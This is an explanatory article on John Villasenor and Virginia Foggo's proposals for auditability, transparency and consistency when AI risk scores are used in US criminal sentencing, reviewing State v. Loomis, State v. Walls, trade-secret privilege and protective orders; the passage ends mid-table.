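# John Villasenor and Virginia Foggo on AI, Due Process and Criminal Sentencing

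## The authors, the risk scores and the rights at stake

In many American states, judges deciding on a sentence can consult a risk assessment, which estimates how likely the defendant is to commit another crime, usually as a score or a band such as "high". The estimate comes from a standard tool, often written by a private company that keeps the tool's workings secret. The US Constitution forbids the government to take a person's liberty without due process of law, and that protection continues after conviction, through sentencing. John Villasenor and Virginia Foggo asked what due process requires when some of the judge's information comes from a computation.

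Villasenor is a professor of engineering, law and public policy at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and was also a non-resident senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, a think tank, when he wrote on the subject. Foggo was a research associate at UCLA School of Law. Their first text, *Algorithms and sentencing*, a Brookings commentary of March 2019, is short and mostly sets out problems. It distinguishes an offender's right to information about the algorithm from the right to know the scores. They illustrate the first with State v. Loomis, a Wisconsin case about the proprietary tool COMPAS, and the second with State v. Walls, a Kansas case about the LSI-R, a questionnaire-based tool. They end by asking how AI tools that keep changing will complicate both rights.

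Villasenor and Foggo answered the next year in *Artificial Intelligence, Due Process, and Criminal Sentencing* (Michigan State Law Review, 2020), proposing three principles they regard as essential to due process. Auditability means that whenever an AI algorithm generates a risk assessment, someone must save a copy of the algorithm and all its input data at that moment, called a snapshot. Transparency means that a company may not use trade-secret law to block a defendant's access to the snapshot, though a court may attach conditions through a protective order. Consistency means that the system must not give materially different scores at different times to defendants with substantially identical profiles.

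### From the interview to the judge

State courts sentenced 87 percent of the people in American prisons, according to *Supervising Sentencing* (O'Leary 2024). O'Leary surveyed the law of all fifty states and obtained almost 200 internal policy documents from the agencies that run probation and parole. In nearly every state, officers of those agencies also write the presentence report, which gives the judge background on a convicted defendant before sentencing. Every state provides for a presentence report in at least some cases, and it is often the judge's main source on both the person and the crime.

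The officer usually starts with an interview and a standard questionnaire. Some questionnaires ask about suicide attempts, sexual abuse or the reason a marriage ended. Most courts have held that the defendant has no right to a lawyer at the interview, and a judge may take silence as a sign of no remorse. Under agency rules, officers describe the crime by summarising police reports and charging documents and comparing them with the defendant's account. The rules do not require officers to question witnesses. If a defendant charged with assault and robbery pleads guilty only to the robbery, the alleged assault still goes into the "official version". O'Leary found that officers then add their own evaluation of such things as the defendant's attitude to the crime or "potential for positive change".

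Risk tools use the same kind of facts, including the crime of conviction, earlier convictions and age, and some add schooling and employment. The tool combines these into a score. Nishi (2019), in *Privatizing Sentencing*, describes how the score typically reaches the judge in the presentence report, as a number with a label of low, medium or high risk. A sound algorithm can still produce a wrong score if the facts are wrong, for example if the file contains somebody else's conviction.

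The practice is older than the present argument about AI. The sociologist Ernest Burgess devised a statistical method for parole decisions in the 1920s, and in 1994 Virginia became the first state to put a statistical risk instrument into sentencing. Villasenor and Foggo follow other scholars in sorting the tools into generations:

- The first was no tool at all, only the judgment of a clinician or a member of the correctional staff.
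- The second, which emerged in the 1970s, scored mainly fixed facts such as criminal history, age and gender.
- The third added facts that can change, such as employment, and looked at the person's needs as well as the risk.
- The fourth turned the results into an individual plan.
- A fifth may use machine learning, in which a program works out from a large body of data which variables go with recidivism (committing a further offence after an earlier one).

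The number of states that use such tools at sentencing depends on what one counts. Nishi reports that about twenty had some form of risk assessment at sentencing in 2014. In September 2017, the National Center for State Courts, which supports state judiciaries, counted at least 18 that had adopted a statewide policy in the previous ten years, and at least five more with local use. The Office of Justice Programs' *National Scan of Policy and Practice in Risk Assessment* found that a large majority of states require risk assessment at some stage, but its survey covered pretrial, jail, prison, release, parole and probation, not sentencing. The best recent description is *United States of America* (2026), an entry in the AI Justice Atlas from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, which reports wide use at sentencing in state and federal courts, with considerable variation in the choice of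 tool.

State laws also differ on whether judges must consider risk assessments. In Kentucky, sentencing judges "shall consider" the results, and Tennessee requires much the same. Louisiana permits courts to use an assessment, but only after an eligible defendant has signed a waiver of confidentiality for the global risk scores. In Washington State, the judge may order a risk assessment report.

### Static and dynamic algorithms

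Villasenor and Foggo distinguish AI from algorithms in general. An algorithm is a sequence of steps towards a goal, and it can be extremely complex without learning anything. For example, the software that turns a hospital scanner's signals into an image typically works the same way on the thousandth patient as on the first. An AI algorithm, in their usage, learns from experience and changes as a result. They illustrate the difference with two chess programs. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, explored 200 million positions a second but rated them by rules that its programmers had written with help from grandmasters. Twenty years later, Google's AlphaZero started with only the rules of the game and learned by playing.

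Read strictly, that definition would exclude a tool built with machine learning and then frozen. The authors include such tools by placing AI risk assessment on a spectrum. At the static end, the manufacturer uses AI to design and tune the algorithm, which stays fixed once it is in service. The manufacturer can know what the algorithm is. A trade-secret claim may still keep a defendant from seeing it, but a court can remove that legal obstacle.

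The most dynamic algorithms keep changing themselves in use. Villasenor and Foggo imagine a presentence tool that monitors news feeds and arrest records across the country for new examples of recidivism. A single new arrest could change the statistical correlations and therefore the weights used to score the next defendant. Possibly no one, not even the manufacturer, would have a copy of the algorithm as it stood when it scored a particular person. If a lawyer asked for it weeks or months later, there might be nothing to disclose, even under a court order. The authors do not recommend building such a tool, and they point out that people convicted of "similar" crimes may not have enough in common for the conduct of some to predict the conduct of others.

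Most of the interesting cases lie in between. A tool that receives an AI-designed upgrade from its manufacturer every six months is close to static. One that runs on the manufacturer's cloud server, with weekly updates drawn from all its customers' data, is close to dynamic. Learning that a tool "uses AI" thus settles rather little; a court would also need to know how often the algorithm changes and whether anyone keeps copies. (The words have another meaning in research on risk factors, where a "dynamic" factor is a fact about a person that can change, such as a job. A completely static algorithm can use dynamic factors.)

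In 2020 Villasenor and Foggo knew of no self-changing algorithm in widespread use in criminal risk assessment, though trade secrecy kept outsiders from being sure. They were certain that such algorithms would come. There is still little public sign of them at sentencing. As of March 2026, the Blavatnik School of Government names three common instruments, the LSI-R, the related LS/CMI and COMPAS. All are familiar tools, and its account describes none as learning while in use. The closest system to the one Villasenor and Foggo imagined is for a stage after sentencing. In *AI Across the Criminal Justice System*, MacKenzie (2026), a retired judge writing with the prosecutor David Wallace, describes IDRACS, a federally funded project that analyses behaviour, treatment and surroundings in real time for people already under supervision in the community.

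MacKenzie and Wallace also raise a more mundane possibility that may matter more at present: vendors adjust the internal parameters of their tools, often without judges knowing. If so, tools in the middle of the spectrum already pose the problem that Villasenor and Foggo expected from those at its far end. CSET's *AI for Judges*, a guide from a Georgetown University research centre, addresses the effect on precedent: a court may have to re-examine an AI application it has already accepted, because the algorithm may have changed since.

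Generative AI, which writes text on request, is newer to the courts. Wroblewski (2026), in *AI in Criminal Justice*, reports that courts now encounter language models that vendors offer for summarising records and drafting documents. The Blavatnik School of Government says courts' use of AI is at an early stage and mentions one product, Learned Hand, that prepares memos for judges by summarising the parties' briefs. According to the R Street Institute's *Due Processing*, federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey had to withdraw AI-assisted rulings that contained made-up quotes and misstated outcomes, and in January 2026 the California Senate passed a bill, SB 574, to bar judges from delegating their decisions to AI.

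Federal defenders have begun to use SentencingStats, a machine-learning product, to argue for shorter sentences on the basis of past sentencing data. The Oxford entry lists no court tool that drafts presentence reports, but machine-drafted text could reach a sentencing judge through a police report, even if no court or probation office had bought an AI product. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, have adopted Draft One, which writes the narrative of a police report from body-camera audio for an officer to edit and approve. Under Indiana's instructions for presentence reports, which O'Leary collected, the writer is to paraphrase the offence from the probable cause affidavit or the police report.

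### The constitutional floor

The Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments both protect people from losing "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law". Procedural due process, the part that concerns sentencing here, requires the government to follow fair procedures before taking any of these. Duke Law (2026) reports that the core of procedural due process is meaningful notice and a meaningful opportunity to respond, and that judges are applying these principles as people challenge government decisions that rely on AI.

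The Supreme Court held in Townsend v. Burke (1948) that a sentence may not rest on materially inaccurate information, meaning false information important enough to affect the sentence. In 2007, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit restated the rule as a right to rebut derogatory information if the judge demonstrably relied on it and the defendant can show it is materially false. This right is hard to use, because the defendant has to find the error, prove it, and connect it to the judge's decision. Someone who cannot see what went into a risk score will struggle to find an error in it.

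United States v. Tucker (1972) applied similar reasoning to a criminal record. The sentencing judge had explicitly considered three earlier felony convictions, two of which turned out several years later to be constitutionally invalid. The Supreme Court ruled for Tucker, reasoning that a judge who had known this would have seen his background in a "dramatically different light". The case bears directly on risk scores because earlier convictions are a standard input. An invalid conviction that raises a score harms the defendant as much as one the judge reads in the file, and it is harder to notice.

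In Williams v. New York (1949), by contrast, the Supreme Court found no violation of due process when a judge imposed a death sentence for a murder committed during a burglary and mentioned thirty other burglaries for which there was no conviction. The Court reasoned that sentencing judges had long had wide discretion over their sources and that the Constitution does not confine them to what they hear in open court. Some later courts have read Williams narrowly. In United States v. Weston (1971), the Ninth Circuit stressed that Williams had not objected to the judge's statements about the other burglaries, and it vacated a sentence that relied on unproven allegations. Still, Villasenor and Foggo show that the broad language of Williams fits much recent practice.

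Several federal appeals courts, for instance, allow sentencing judges to use evidence that the police obtained unlawfully and that a trial court would have to exclude. The Federal Rules of Evidence, apart from those on privilege, do not apply at sentencing at all. The states vary:

| Jurisdiction | Rules of evidence at sentencing (privilege aside) |
|---|---|
| Federal courts, Wisconsin, Illinois, Indiana | Do not apply |
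| Texas | Apply |
| Virginia | Mandatory in some proceedings, including capital murder sentencing; optional in others |
| Washington State | Courts need not apply them |
| New Jersey | Courts may relax them for relevant and trustworthy evidence |

Rule 32 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure gives federal defendants some procedural help. They must receive the presentence report, including any risk assessment in it, at least 35 days before sentencing unless they waive that period. Both sides then have 14 days to object in writing, and the court must rule on each dispute or find that it will not affect the sentence. But Rule 32 binds only federal courts, and state courts sentence most people. Villasenor and Foggo conclude that due process protection is certainly lower at sentencing than at trial, but that the cases leave it very unclear how much lower.

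### Whether scores affect severity

These concerns matter more because risk scores can affect the length or kind of punishment, though official guidance has come close to denying it. In its 2017 guidance, *Use of Risk and Needs Assessment Information in State Sentencing Proceedings*, the National Center for State Courts addresses whether courts use the scores to decide the appropriate severity of punishment. Its answer, which Villasenor and Foggo quote, begins with "No", because state courts have disapproved of scores as aggravating factors. But the Center adds later in the same answer that the information may help to determine whether a low-risk offender should avoid prison or serve less time there.

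The authors object that the two cannot both be true. If a low score can shorten a sentence, scores affect severity, and a defendant wrongly rated high-risk loses a reduction that an accurate score would have brought.

The due process objection is that the person with the mistaken score spends longer in prison because of false information. A defender of the guidance could argue that the crime fixes the proper sentence and a score can only lower it, so nobody receives more than the crime deserves. That is a respectable position on what punishment should be, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the false information still lengthens the person's time in prison.

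Risk scores affect sentences in practice. The Blavatnik School of Government cites studies in which judges who used risk assessment tools gave low-risk defendants shorter sentences, although racial disparities persisted. *Assessing Risk*, an article in the journal Judicature, quotes the American Law Institute's 2017 revision of the Model Penal Code, which would let courts give an unusually low-risk offender a community sanction or a shorter prison term than statute or guidelines indicate. Villasenor and Foggo do not object to considering risk, which they think can reduce bias and disparities if courts do it properly. They want participants in the debate to acknowledge that the scores influence sentencing. How much influence the scores have probably depends on the judge as well as the statute. In *Judging Risk*, Garrett and Monahan (2020) set out to explain why decision-makers so often fail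 to use these tools consistently.

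## What courts have let defendants see: Loomis, Walls and earlier cases

### Secrecy before algorithms

Courts dealt with secret sentencing information long before they dealt with secret algorithms. In 1974 a Florida judge sentenced Gardner to death for murder, although the jury had recommended life imprisonment. The judge relied partly on a presentence report, part of which the court kept from Gardner and his lawyer. In Gardner v. Florida (1977), the US Supreme Court vacated the sentence. Justice Stevens, writing for himself and two colleagues, concluded that the state had violated due process by using "information which he had no opportunity to deny or explain". Stevens also warned that people who are promised secrecy may pass on gossip, and that the promise may keep officials from checking it.

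Gardner can be read narrowly, because it concerned a death sentence and Stevens did not write for a majority of the Court. The Supreme Court had also held in Morrissey v. Brewer (1972), a parole case, that different situations call for different procedures. Villasenor and Foggo accept that capital cases deserve the most protection, but they think it illogical to confine Gardner to them. In State v. Skaff (1989), Wisconsin's Court of Appeals likewise saw no reason to withhold Gardner's protection from people facing lesser penalties, and it ruled that a judge could not simply refuse to let a defendant read the presentence report.

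Federal appeals courts have given defendants less access. In United States v. Headspeth (1988), the Fourth Circuit allowed a court to withhold the probation officer's sentencing recommendation, which it regarded as a subjective judgment on facts found elsewhere in the report. The Ninth Circuit agreed in United States v. Baldrich (2006), noting that all the facts behind the recommendation had come out in the report or in open court. In Stewart v. Erwin (2007), the Sixth Circuit held that the Supreme Court had not clearly established a right to see everything a sentencing judge relied on. The Ninth Circuit observed in United States v. Eyraud (2015) that no federal appeals court had yet found such a right.

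Villasenor and Foggo use these cases to make a reasonable, though "certainly not ironclad", argument that defendants have a right to see the facts a judge considers. They concede that defendants may have little or no right to see recommendations based on those facts. A risk score is hard to classify because the data that go into it are plainly facts, while the score itself looks more like a probation officer's opinion. Villasenor and Foggo nevertheless argue that due process forbids withholding any of it, including the algorithm and how it changes, because the defendant would then be unable to look for flaws that overstate the risk.

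That goes further than the cases they cite, but the reasoning in Headspeth gives them some support. The Fourth Circuit thought Headspeth did not need the recommendation because the underlying facts were in the report. When a proprietary tool is used, the report does not contain the weight given to each fact or the data on other offenders from which the manufacturer derived the weights.

Villasenor and Foggo doubt that showing an algorithm to be fair removes a defendant's need to see inside it. The defendant would have to trust that whoever vouched for the algorithm had overlooked nothing, and an algorithm that keeps changing might not stay fair.

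### State v. Loomis

The leading case on a secret algorithm at sentencing arose from a drive-by shooting in La Crosse, Wisconsin, in February 2013. The facts come mainly from the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car during the shooting and charged him with five offences. Loomis said he had driven it only afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and operating a vehicle without the owner's consent. The prosecution dismissed the other three but had them "read in", which meant the judge could consider them at sentencing.

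The presentence report included a COMPAS assessment, which rates the risk of pretrial, general and violent recidivism on separate scales of one to ten. Loomis scored as high-risk on all three. The report carried a warning that the scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether someone went to prison, but the prosecutor cited them anyway. The judge told Loomis that the assessment identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". In ruling out probation, the judge mentioned the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, including his history on supervision, and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized".

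Loomis received four years for fleeing and seven for operating the vehicle, to be served consecutively. Six of the eleven years were to be spent in confinement and five under supervision in the community. The maximum for the two offences was seventeen and a half years.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, the forensic psychologist David Thompson, testified that a judge looking at the COMPAS bar charts does not know how the tool compares the defendant with other people, or even whether those people are from Wisconsin, New York or California. The trial judge refused, and the case went to the Wisconsin Supreme Court. In the *Brief of Defendant-Appellant*, Loomis's lawyer, Rosenberg (2015), compared him to a defendant who may read the recommendation in a presentence report but not the findings behind it.

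The court thought Gardner was an imperfect comparison. It accepted that Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, did not disclose how it weighed the factors. But the assessment came with a list of 21 questions and answers, which recorded, for example, that Loomis had twelve earlier arrests and had returned to custody at least five times while on parole. Loomis could check those answers. He also saw the same scores as the judge and could argue that other information showed they were wrong.

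This partly answers Rosenberg's complaint, since Loomis had seen much more than a bare recommendation. If the list had included another man's arrest, he could have pointed it out, but he could not have found an error in the calculation. Villasenor and Foggo give the deliberately unrealistic example of a software defect that raises the risk category of anyone whose crime took place in a zip code ending in 3. All the answers on a defendant's list could be right and the score still wrong, and the defendant would have no reason to suspect it.

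At the same sentencing hearing, the judge mistakenly believed, in a separate case against Loomis, that pills he had sold had led to a death. Rosenberg recounts that the State later conceded the mistake and that the judge modified the sentence in that case. The right to accurate information protected Loomis there because he could see the false fact.

Loomis also argued that COMPAS deprived him of an individual sentence because it compares a defendant with a group. The court agreed that it makes this comparison. It quoted Wisconsin's Department of Corrections, which explained that a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a history of failed supervision will score medium or high for violence even if they have never committed a violent offence. But the court answered that a judge must treat the score as one factor among several and can disagree with it. The department expects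 its staff to disagree with such assessments in about 10 percent of cases. The court also rejected an objection to the tool's use of gender, which it thought made the scores more accurate.

### The conditions on using COMPAS

The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores when diverting low-risk offenders from prison, assessing whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, and setting the conditions of that supervision. Judges may not use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and a score may not be the deciding factor in whether someone is supervised in the community. Judges must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

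These rules are hard to reconcile, because a low score that keeps someone out of prison has affected the punishment. The court was following earlier guidance from the National Center for State Courts, whose 2017 answer on severity has the same problem.

Any presentence report with a COMPAS assessment must now list the limits on its use and give the judge five cautions:

- Because COMPAS is proprietary, the judge cannot learn how it weighs factors or calculates scores.
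- The scores rest on group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as higher risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a study to validate it for Wisconsin. Such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
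- The Department of Corrections was to use COMPAS for decisions on treatment, supervision and parole; its developers did not design it for sentencing.

The court expected the list of cautions to change with the evidence. *State v. Loomis* (2017), a comment on the case in the Harvard Law Review, argues that the cautions will probably not do much good. Judges who read that studies have "raised questions" do not learn how serious the questions are, and without access to the method they cannot tell how much to discount a score.

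All the justices agreed on the result, but two wrote separately. Chief Justice Roggensack was concerned that the majority had used "consider" and "rely" interchangeably. In her view, a judge may consider COMPAS along with other factors, but relying on it for the sentence would violate due process. Justice Abrahamson would have required trial judges to discuss the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record. She also wrote that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and had received few answers. The majority had nevertheless refused to let Northpointe file a brief, which Abrahamson called a mistake because the court "needed all the help it could get". Her account casts doubt on the value of the five cautions, because a trial judge who has only the presentence report will usually know less about COMPAS than the justices did after a full appeal.

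Loomis petitioned the US Supreme Court in October 2016. The docket in SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin* shows that the justices asked for the federal government's opinion in March 2017. The U.S. Solicitor General's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* recommended denying the petition. The government acknowledged that risk scores raised new constitutional questions, which might merit the Court's attention in a future case. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Solicitor General files amicus brief regarding COMPAS in Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2017), the government thought this case unsuitable because Wisconsin had approved COMPAS only for narrow purposes, and because the sentence would have been the same without the scores and was not based on undisclosed information. The last reason holds only if the secret algorithm does not count as information. In June 2017 the Supreme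 Court declined to hear the case, which left the Wisconsin ruling in place without endorsing it.

### If the score changes nothing, why use it?

Villasenor and Foggo see a paradox in the Wisconsin ruling and explain it most fully in their Brookings commentary. If judges may use a secret score only when they would reach the same decision without it, there is no point in using it. If the score might affect the decision, a court cannot set the due process question aside. They would ask whether and how the judge used the score, rather than whether it was "determinative".

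This goes too far as a criticism of the court's general rule. The court described the score as a relevant factor, and a factor can influence a decision without determining it. Suppose the crime and the defendant's record would justify either strict probation or a short prison term. A low score might lead the judge to choose probation, which the other factors would still independently support. Roggensack's distinction between considering a score and relying on it likewise allows the score some influence.

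The paradox is a stronger objection to the court's finding that Loomis's trial judge had given COMPAS "little or no weight" and would have imposed exactly the same sentence without it. The main evidence for that finding was the judge's own statement in January 2015, seventeen months after the sentencing.

The finding had other support. The State's *Brief of Plaintiff-Respondent* (Schimel and Remington, 2016) shows that most of the judge's remarks at sentencing concerned ordinary matters, such as Loomis's long record of serious offences, his need for treatment and the danger of the shooting. Loomis's lawyer also acknowledged at oral argument that he would not be contesting the sentence if the judge had never referred to COMPAS.

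But the judge had given the score as a reason at the time. Rosenberg points out that, at a hearing in July 2014, the same judge said judges regularly received training in using COMPAS to choose between prison and community supervision. The State had argued in the trial court that the judge did not rely on the score, but abandoned the argument on appeal. Rosenberg also cites State v. Travis (2013), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a judge's later denial of having relied on inaccurate information does not settle whether the judge relied on it. Travis differs from Loomis's case because the information in Travis was known to be wrong. Loomis had not shown that his score was wrong, and his complaint was that secrecy prevented him from testing it.

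A judge could also be mistaken about what influenced the sentence. The Harvard comment refers to research on anchoring, the tendency to let available evidence, however weak, shape a later decision. A judge who sees an unexpectedly high score may lengthen the sentence without realizing that the score had an effect.

The court's finding that Loomis would have received the same sentence without the score is, if true, a coherent reason to refuse him a new hearing. For a defendant whose score did affect the sentence, the Wisconsin decision rests on the court's other argument, that seeing the answers and the scores is enough.

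### State v. Walls

The Kansas Court of Appeals ruled on such a defendant in *State of Kansas v. John Keith Walls* (2017), in the same month that the US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case. Walls had pleaded no contest to making a criminal threat, for which the presumptive sentence was probation. An LSI-R assessment classed him as high-risk and high-needs. State law allowed a judge to place him with community corrections, a more closely supervised form of probation, only if the LSI-R showed at least a moderate risk, so his score made him eligible.

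Walls's lawyer disputed the result because Walls had no history of violence, no alcohol or drug problem and only nonviolent misdemeanours on his record. The lawyer asked for the complete assessment but received only its cover page, which gave numbers under general headings. The trial judge refused to release the rest. Kansas law entitled the defence to "diagnostic reports", but the judge took this to mean medical reports and so to exclude the LSI-R, which a court services officer had carried out.

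The appeals court vacated the sentence and ordered that Walls have access to the full assessment, including the questions, his answers and the score for each item. It reasoned that the law had required the judge to rely on the LSI-R, so denying Walls access had kept him from challenging its accuracy. No one could rule out that the score had affected the sentence.

In their Brookings commentary, Villasenor and Foggo present Walls as a victory for due process, which it was, but a narrower one than their account suggests. The opinion is unpublished, which limits its value as precedent. The court first decided that a Kansas statute gave the defence a right to the presentence report, which included the LSI-R, and only then added a short passage on due process. It also excluded proprietary material from its order, noting that Walls had not requested any.

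The ruling therefore does not conflict with Loomis. Walls had to appeal to get the kind of information that Loomis had received with his report. He also got more than Loomis did, because the item scores show how much each answer counted towards the total. But the court did not decide whether a defendant can see a company's trade secrets.

### Indiana and Michigan

The Indiana Supreme Court had accepted risk tools with fewer reservations in Malenchik v. State (2010). Two years earlier, in Rhodes v. State, the state's Court of Appeals had held that relying on the LSI-R undercut a judge's responsibility to craft an individual sentence. The Indiana Supreme Court disapproved of that decision, citing a "growing body of impressive research" in favour of the tools. But it ruled that scores are not aggravating or mitigating circumstances and should not determine the total length of a sentence, though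 judges could use them to decide how a person would serve it. The Wisconsin court later drew on this passage when it set its own limits.

In People v. Younglove (2019), also unpublished, the Michigan Court of Appeals rejected several defendants' arguments, including that COMPAS scores lacked transparency. The court compared the scores to the opinions of probation agents, which presentence reports routinely include. That comparison places the scores in the category where, under Villasenor and Foggo's distinction, a defendant's right of access is weakest. It is not entirely convincing, because a judge who doubts an agent's opinion can ask the agent to explain it, but an agent who attaches a COMPAS score cannot explain how Northpointe weighted the answers.

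Justice Cavanagh of the Michigan Supreme Court has since expressed similar doubts. In *People of Michigan v. Jose Humberto Canedo* (2021), she agreed with the court's decision not to hear an appeal from a defendant who had not fully raised the COMPAS issues, but she wrote separately. Michigan defendants are entitled to a reasonable opportunity to challenge the information in a presentence report. Cavanagh found it unclear what it would mean to measure the accuracy of a prediction about one person's future conduct, or how anyone could challenge the prediction "without knowing how it was formulated". She also found it unclear whether the company regularly updated the software to keep it accurate. Her lone concurrence binds no other court, but she took seriously a problem the Wisconsin majority had passed over, which is that a defendant can check every answer and still be unable to contest the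 score.

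## Keeping and disclosing the algorithm despite trade secrets

To contest the calculation behind a score, a defendant's expert must be able to rerun it. If the algorithm has changed since the assessment, the expert can do that only if somebody kept a copy of the earlier version. Auditability, the first principle Villasenor and Foggo propose, therefore requires a snapshot of every assessment, including the many that nobody will dispute.

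### What a snapshot contains

A snapshot has three parts. The first is general data, such as the recidivism rate among people convicted of similar crimes in the same state. This data may change once a year with a manufacturer's upgrade, or after every new conviction if the system monitors court databases. The second is the defendant's own data, such as earlier arrests. The third is the algorithm, the exact mathematical and logical steps that turned the data into a score. An expert who has all three can repeat the assessment years later and get the same result.

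A snapshot also shows which calculation an agency ran, and agencies can run the wrong one. In *The Right to a Glass Box* (2024), law professor Brandon Garrett and computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, both at Duke University, write that Broward County, Florida, apparently used the wrong COMPAS scale for years, rating people awaiting trial with a score meant for parole. A defendant who saw only the answers and the score could not have noticed the error.

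Villasenor and Foggo expect storage to cost very little. They suppose an algorithm uses 100 pieces of general and personal information, averaging 40 bytes each. Each assessment would then take 4,000 bytes, so a four-terabyte disk, which cost under $100 in 2020, would hold a billion records. The algorithm itself takes up more space, but they think the amount would still be modest.

One way to keep an algorithm is to save its complete code, with all the programs and parameters it needs to run. An expert can then repeat the original score or try other inputs. But code can be hard to read, especially when another program generated it. The alternative is pseudocode, which describes the steps in a form that people can read and programmers can turn back into code. If the pseudocode gets a step wrong, though, the expert will be studying a different algorithm from the one that produced the score.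 A court would do better to require the code as the record and treat pseudocode as a guide to it.

Villasenor and Foggo's estimates suit a tool with a few dozen inputs, but large models need more storage. A neural network makes predictions through long chains of simple calculations and stores what it has learned in numbers called parameters. Pseudocode for one would be short and nearly useless, because it would describe little more than multiplication and addition, while the parameters determined the result. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. One copy is cheap to store, but if the model changed after every assessment, a thousand assessments would fill 500 four-terabyte disks, unless the manufacturer stored only the changes.

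Some models also use chance. A language model typically picks each word at random from a set of likely ones, so the same request can produce different texts. To reproduce its output, an expert would need the exact request, any documents the model used, the settings, and the seed, a number from which the computer generates its random choices. Differences in hardware or software can also change the result, so the snapshot should record both. Even with all of this, the expert would have to run the model many times with different seeds to discover, for example, that a defendant scores 8 with one seed and 5 with another.

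Villasenor and Foggo suggest two ways to keep the snapshot. The manufacturer could keep it, since it knows the software best, but they acknowledge that somebody would have to verify that it was complying. Alternatively, the snapshot could go in a digital appendix to the presentence report, encrypted to protect the company's secrets. This would tie it to the defendant's file, but they note that it requires a plan for managing the decryption keys. That plan matters because if only the manufacturer has the key, the defendant still depends on the manufacturer. Wherever the snapshot is kept, it has to last, because problems with a sentence can emerge long afterward, as in Tucker, where the invalid convictions came to light several years after the sentence.

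### The trade-secret claim

Companies claim trade secrecy for how their tools work, including the source code (the program as programmers wrote it) and the weight given to each factor. This protection has become more important to them because, according to the law blog Written Description (2017), data-driven systems have been harder to patent since the Supreme Court's Alice decision, and a 2016 federal statute seems to have made trade secrets more valuable.

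Villasenor and Foggo accept that a company may need trade secrets to stay ahead of competitors, and they would not make it publish them on the internet. But they object to the company keeping those secrets from the defendant. In *Elevating Corporate Profits over Individual Liberty*, Michaels (2023) describes a case that shows the harm, taken from research by the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler. A New York prisoner lost his chance of parole because of a flawed risk score. He found a mistake in the data but could not prove that it mattered, because the developer treated the weights as a trade secret. With a snapshot of the algorithm, an expert could have corrected the mistake and recalculated the score.

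Villasenor and Foggo credit Wexler with suggesting protective orders for this purpose before they did. In *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018), Wexler argued that there should be no trade-secret privilege in criminal proceedings. An evidentiary privilege lets someone withhold information that a court could otherwise demand. Wexler calls this one ahistorical, harmful to defendants and unnecessary to protect the secret's owner.

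Pamela Samuelson's review of the article in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, summarises the history of the trade secret privilege. Courts at first recognised no such privilege, because they cared more about the truth than about a witness's secrets. In the early twentieth century the judge Learned Hand opposed creating one, while John Wigmore, who wrote a leading treatise on evidence, supported it. A model code adopted Wigmore's view, but only for civil cases. In 1991 California became the first state to extend the privilege to criminal cases, aiming to stop secrets from reaching the public during a trial. No appellate court used it to keep information from a defendant until 2015.

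Developers reply that they will not invest in such software if they cannot protect it. Wexler answers that defendants and their lawyers are unlikely to become competitors, and that courts can already reject abusive requests and attach conditions to the rest. Prizes and government grants could also pay for development. The argument about competitors is convincing when applied to the defendant and the lawyer, but less so when applied to the expert, who may well work in the same field. A court would need to approve the expert and prohibit any other use of the code.

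Wexler's proposal is similar to Villasenor and Foggo's, though it sounds more radical. Without the privilege, a company could still sue anyone who stole its code or broke a duty to keep it secret. Villasenor and Foggo would also leave the company its trade-secret rights and take away only its power to refuse disclosure. The proposals differ more over what a defendant must show to get access. Wexler would have courts use protective orders for evidence that meets the ordinary requirements for discovery or a subpoena. Villasenor and Foggo derive access from due process itself, which could help a defendant at sentencing if the discovery and subpoena rules don't provide it.

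### How a protective order works, and who pays

Patent courts have long dealt with this problem. A patent holder who suspects a competitor's software of infringement usually needs to read the source code, and the competitor will say that the code is a trade secret. Michaels quotes a judge in the litigation between Apple and Samsung who called handing over source code "disruptive, expensive, and fraught with monumental opportunities to screw up", but still held that the accused company must produce it, subject to limits on burden and proportion.

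Typically, the accused company loads the code onto a computer with no internet connection, in a dedicated room at its lawyers' offices. The patent holder's outside lawyers and technical experts may inspect the code there, but its own employees usually may not. The computer may have to stay available for weeks or months, sometimes with a law firm employee in the next room during every visit. Penalties for breaking the terms can be severe. In one case, the court ordered that any party who did so would have to drop its claims permanently.

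Michaels finds it perverse that criminal courts refuse access more often than patent courts do, since a criminal defendant has more at stake and disclosure is less risky for the company. Procedure may partly explain the difference. In a passage reprinted by Boing Boing (2018), Wexler points out that civil litigants have much wider rights to obtain information from each other, so the same rule of evidence can have very different effects in civil and criminal courts.

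Most defendants could not afford what patent litigants spend. Villasenor and Foggo suggest that civil rights and criminal justice organisations could pay, because a successful challenge would help everyone scored by the same or a similar algorithm. This is a sensible use of their money, but they would have to choose their cases, and most people with a doubtful score would still have no expert.

A protective order could also undermine the wider benefit the authors expect. If it forbids the expert to discuss the code outside the case, the next defendant may never hear about a flaw the expert found. Courts could let experts report flaws without revealing the code. If the algorithm changes itself, the expert would also have to check whether each defendant's snapshot contained the flaw.

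Villasenor and Foggo accept that defendants could in theory use what they learn to get better scores, and they recommend inputs that are not too subjective. It is easier to adjust an answer about attitudes to crime than to change a date of birth or a court record. The risk is smaller still under their proposal, because the defendant sees the snapshot only after the score exists. Only people who have not yet been interviewed could exploit it, and the order would forbid anyone to coach them with it.

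### Rulings on source code

Criminal courts have disagreed about access. The best-known disputes concern forensic software, which produces evidence for a trial, and not risk scores. These are some of the main rulings described by Garrett and Rudin and in Samuelson's review:

| Case | Software | Ruling on access |
|---|---|---|
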